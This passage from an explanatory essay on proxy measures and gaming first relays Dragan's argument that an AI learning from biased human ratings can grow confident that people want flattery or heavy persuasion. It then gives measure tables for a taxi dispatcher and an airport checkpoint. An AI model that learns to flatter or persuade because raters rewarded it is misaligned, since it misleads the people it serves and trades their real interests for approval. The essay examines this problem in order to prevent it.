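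Dragan replies that a machine should keep track of its uncertainty about what people want instead of settling on one best guess. If the answers people liked happened to contain emojis, the machine should consider that people may have liked something else about them. It should also stay uncertain about extremes. A little persuasion may have been useful in training, but that doesn't show whether people want a lot of it.

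She concedes that this doesn't help when the feedback is consistently wrong. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, although the frank one serves them better. A machine that treats the ratings as accurate would still be uncertain after ten ratings which answer people want, but after 10,000 it would be nearly certain, wrongly, that they want the flattering one. More ratings of the same kind can't correct the error, but evidence with a different bias might, such as the same people's reports a month later of which answer had helped.

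A learned objective is still an improvement when the designer forgot something. The designers of the dispatcher and the checkpoint already know many of the ways to cheat, so a set of ordinary measures can prevent much of the cheating.

### A set of measures for the dispatcher

A taxi company could give its dispatcher one quantity to maximise and set limits on the rest. A reasonable choice is useful distance, the total length of the shortest routes for all completed trips, so detours add nothing. Unlike a count of trips, it doesn't favour short ones, and it falls when drivers spend too much of their time travelling to distant pickups.

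The figures in the table are illustrative, and a real company would have to choose its own.

| Measure | What it guards against | How someone could game it | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful distance, as high as possible | Refused riders, detours and wild goose chases | Favouring long trips, which need fewer pickups per kilometre | Riders who want short trips |
| In every district, and for short and long trips alike, at least 60% of people who look for a ride complete one | Neglected districts, and riders who see a long wait and never make a request | Merging a badly served district with a well-served one | A local council that surveys residents, including those who have given up on the app |
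| 95% of riders get picked up within 15 minutes of first asking, and anyone who gives up counts as late | Long waits hidden by a good average, and delays before the app assigns a car | Marking a car as arrived before it gets there | Riders, whose phones record when the trip began |
| The median driver earns at least £15 an hour online, after costs | Raising total income by recruiting more drivers | Logging drivers off in quiet periods so that those hours don't count | Drivers who keep their own records |
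| A thorough check of one trip in 50, chosen at random | Fake trips and false locations | Paying a friend to take a real but pointless trip | An auditor outside the dispatch team who sees the same pairs recurring |
| A review every three months by riders, drivers and staff | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Filling the panel with people who agree with the company | Whoever loses out, if the company publishes the minutes |

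The limits can change which dispatcher the company picks. Suppose dispatcher A covers 1,000 useful kilometres an hour and serves 62% of people in its worst district, while B covers 1,080 and serves 41%. If the company gives one point per kilometre and two per percentage point, A scores 1,124 and B scores 1,162, so it would choose B. With the 60% limit, it would choose A, because B serves too few people in its worst district.

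Sometimes no dispatcher will meet every limit. For instance, more drivers shorten waits but may push hourly earnings below £15. The company then has to raise fares, spend its own money or relax one of the limits. With a weighted sum, the dispatcher would have made that choice without anyone noticing. The company can publish all these rules and keep secret only which trips it will check.

### A set of measures for the checkpoint

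A checkpoint should maximise detection, and covert tests give the best available estimate of it. Managers can keep recording seizures and arrests, but nobody's pay or promotion should depend on those counts.

| Measure | What it guards against | How someone could game it | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate in covert tests, with separate figures for expert and ordinary testers | Mistaking a quiet year or a pile of penknives for good screening | Warning the screeners, or sending clumsier testers | A second team that tests several checkpoints at once, leaves, and gets different results |
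| Screeners stop at most 5% of harmless passengers for an extra search | Catching threats by searching everyone | Waving flagged bags through without a search | Anyone who compares the scanner's log with camera footage |
| 95% of passengers get through within 20 minutes, with no reward for doing better | Intolerable queues, and pressure to rush once they are short enough | Holding people back outside the timed area | Passengers, and airlines whose customers miss flights |
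| Detection of fake weapons in X-ray images, alongside false alarms, for training only | Screeners who lose the habit of finding anything | Memorising the pictures | The software's supplier, who can compare results on old and new pictures |
| The share of known weaknesses that pass a repeat test within six months | Finding faults and leaving them unfixed | Making the repeat test easier | The testers who found the weakness |
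| Confidential reports from screeners to an inspector outside the agency | Leaks that make the test results look good | Punishing people who report problems | The inspector, if one airport's reports suddenly stop |

The covert test results work best as a national figure. An airport that runs only 25 tests and has a true detection rate of 80% could easily score 64% or 96% by luck. Ranking airports on these scores would reward luck and give their managers a strong reason to cheat, so the local results should be used for training.

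MIT Sloan Management Review notes that TSA moves screeners between posts so that attackers can't study or befriend whoever will be on duty. Changing the testers and their bags often enough can similarly protect the tests, by making both harder for screeners to recognise.

Short queues and good detection will still conflict. If a checkpoint can't meet the 20-minute limit without rushing, its manager should be able to open another lane or report that the limit can't be met. A manager who can do neither will probably rush the screening, because passengers complain about long queues the same day.

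Even honest results cover only the attacks that testers know how to imitate, and none of these measures shows how many attackers stayed away. Somebody has to keep studying how real attackers work and choose new tests to match. The inspector could ask outside experts to review those choices, but may never learn which attacks the testers failed to imagine.
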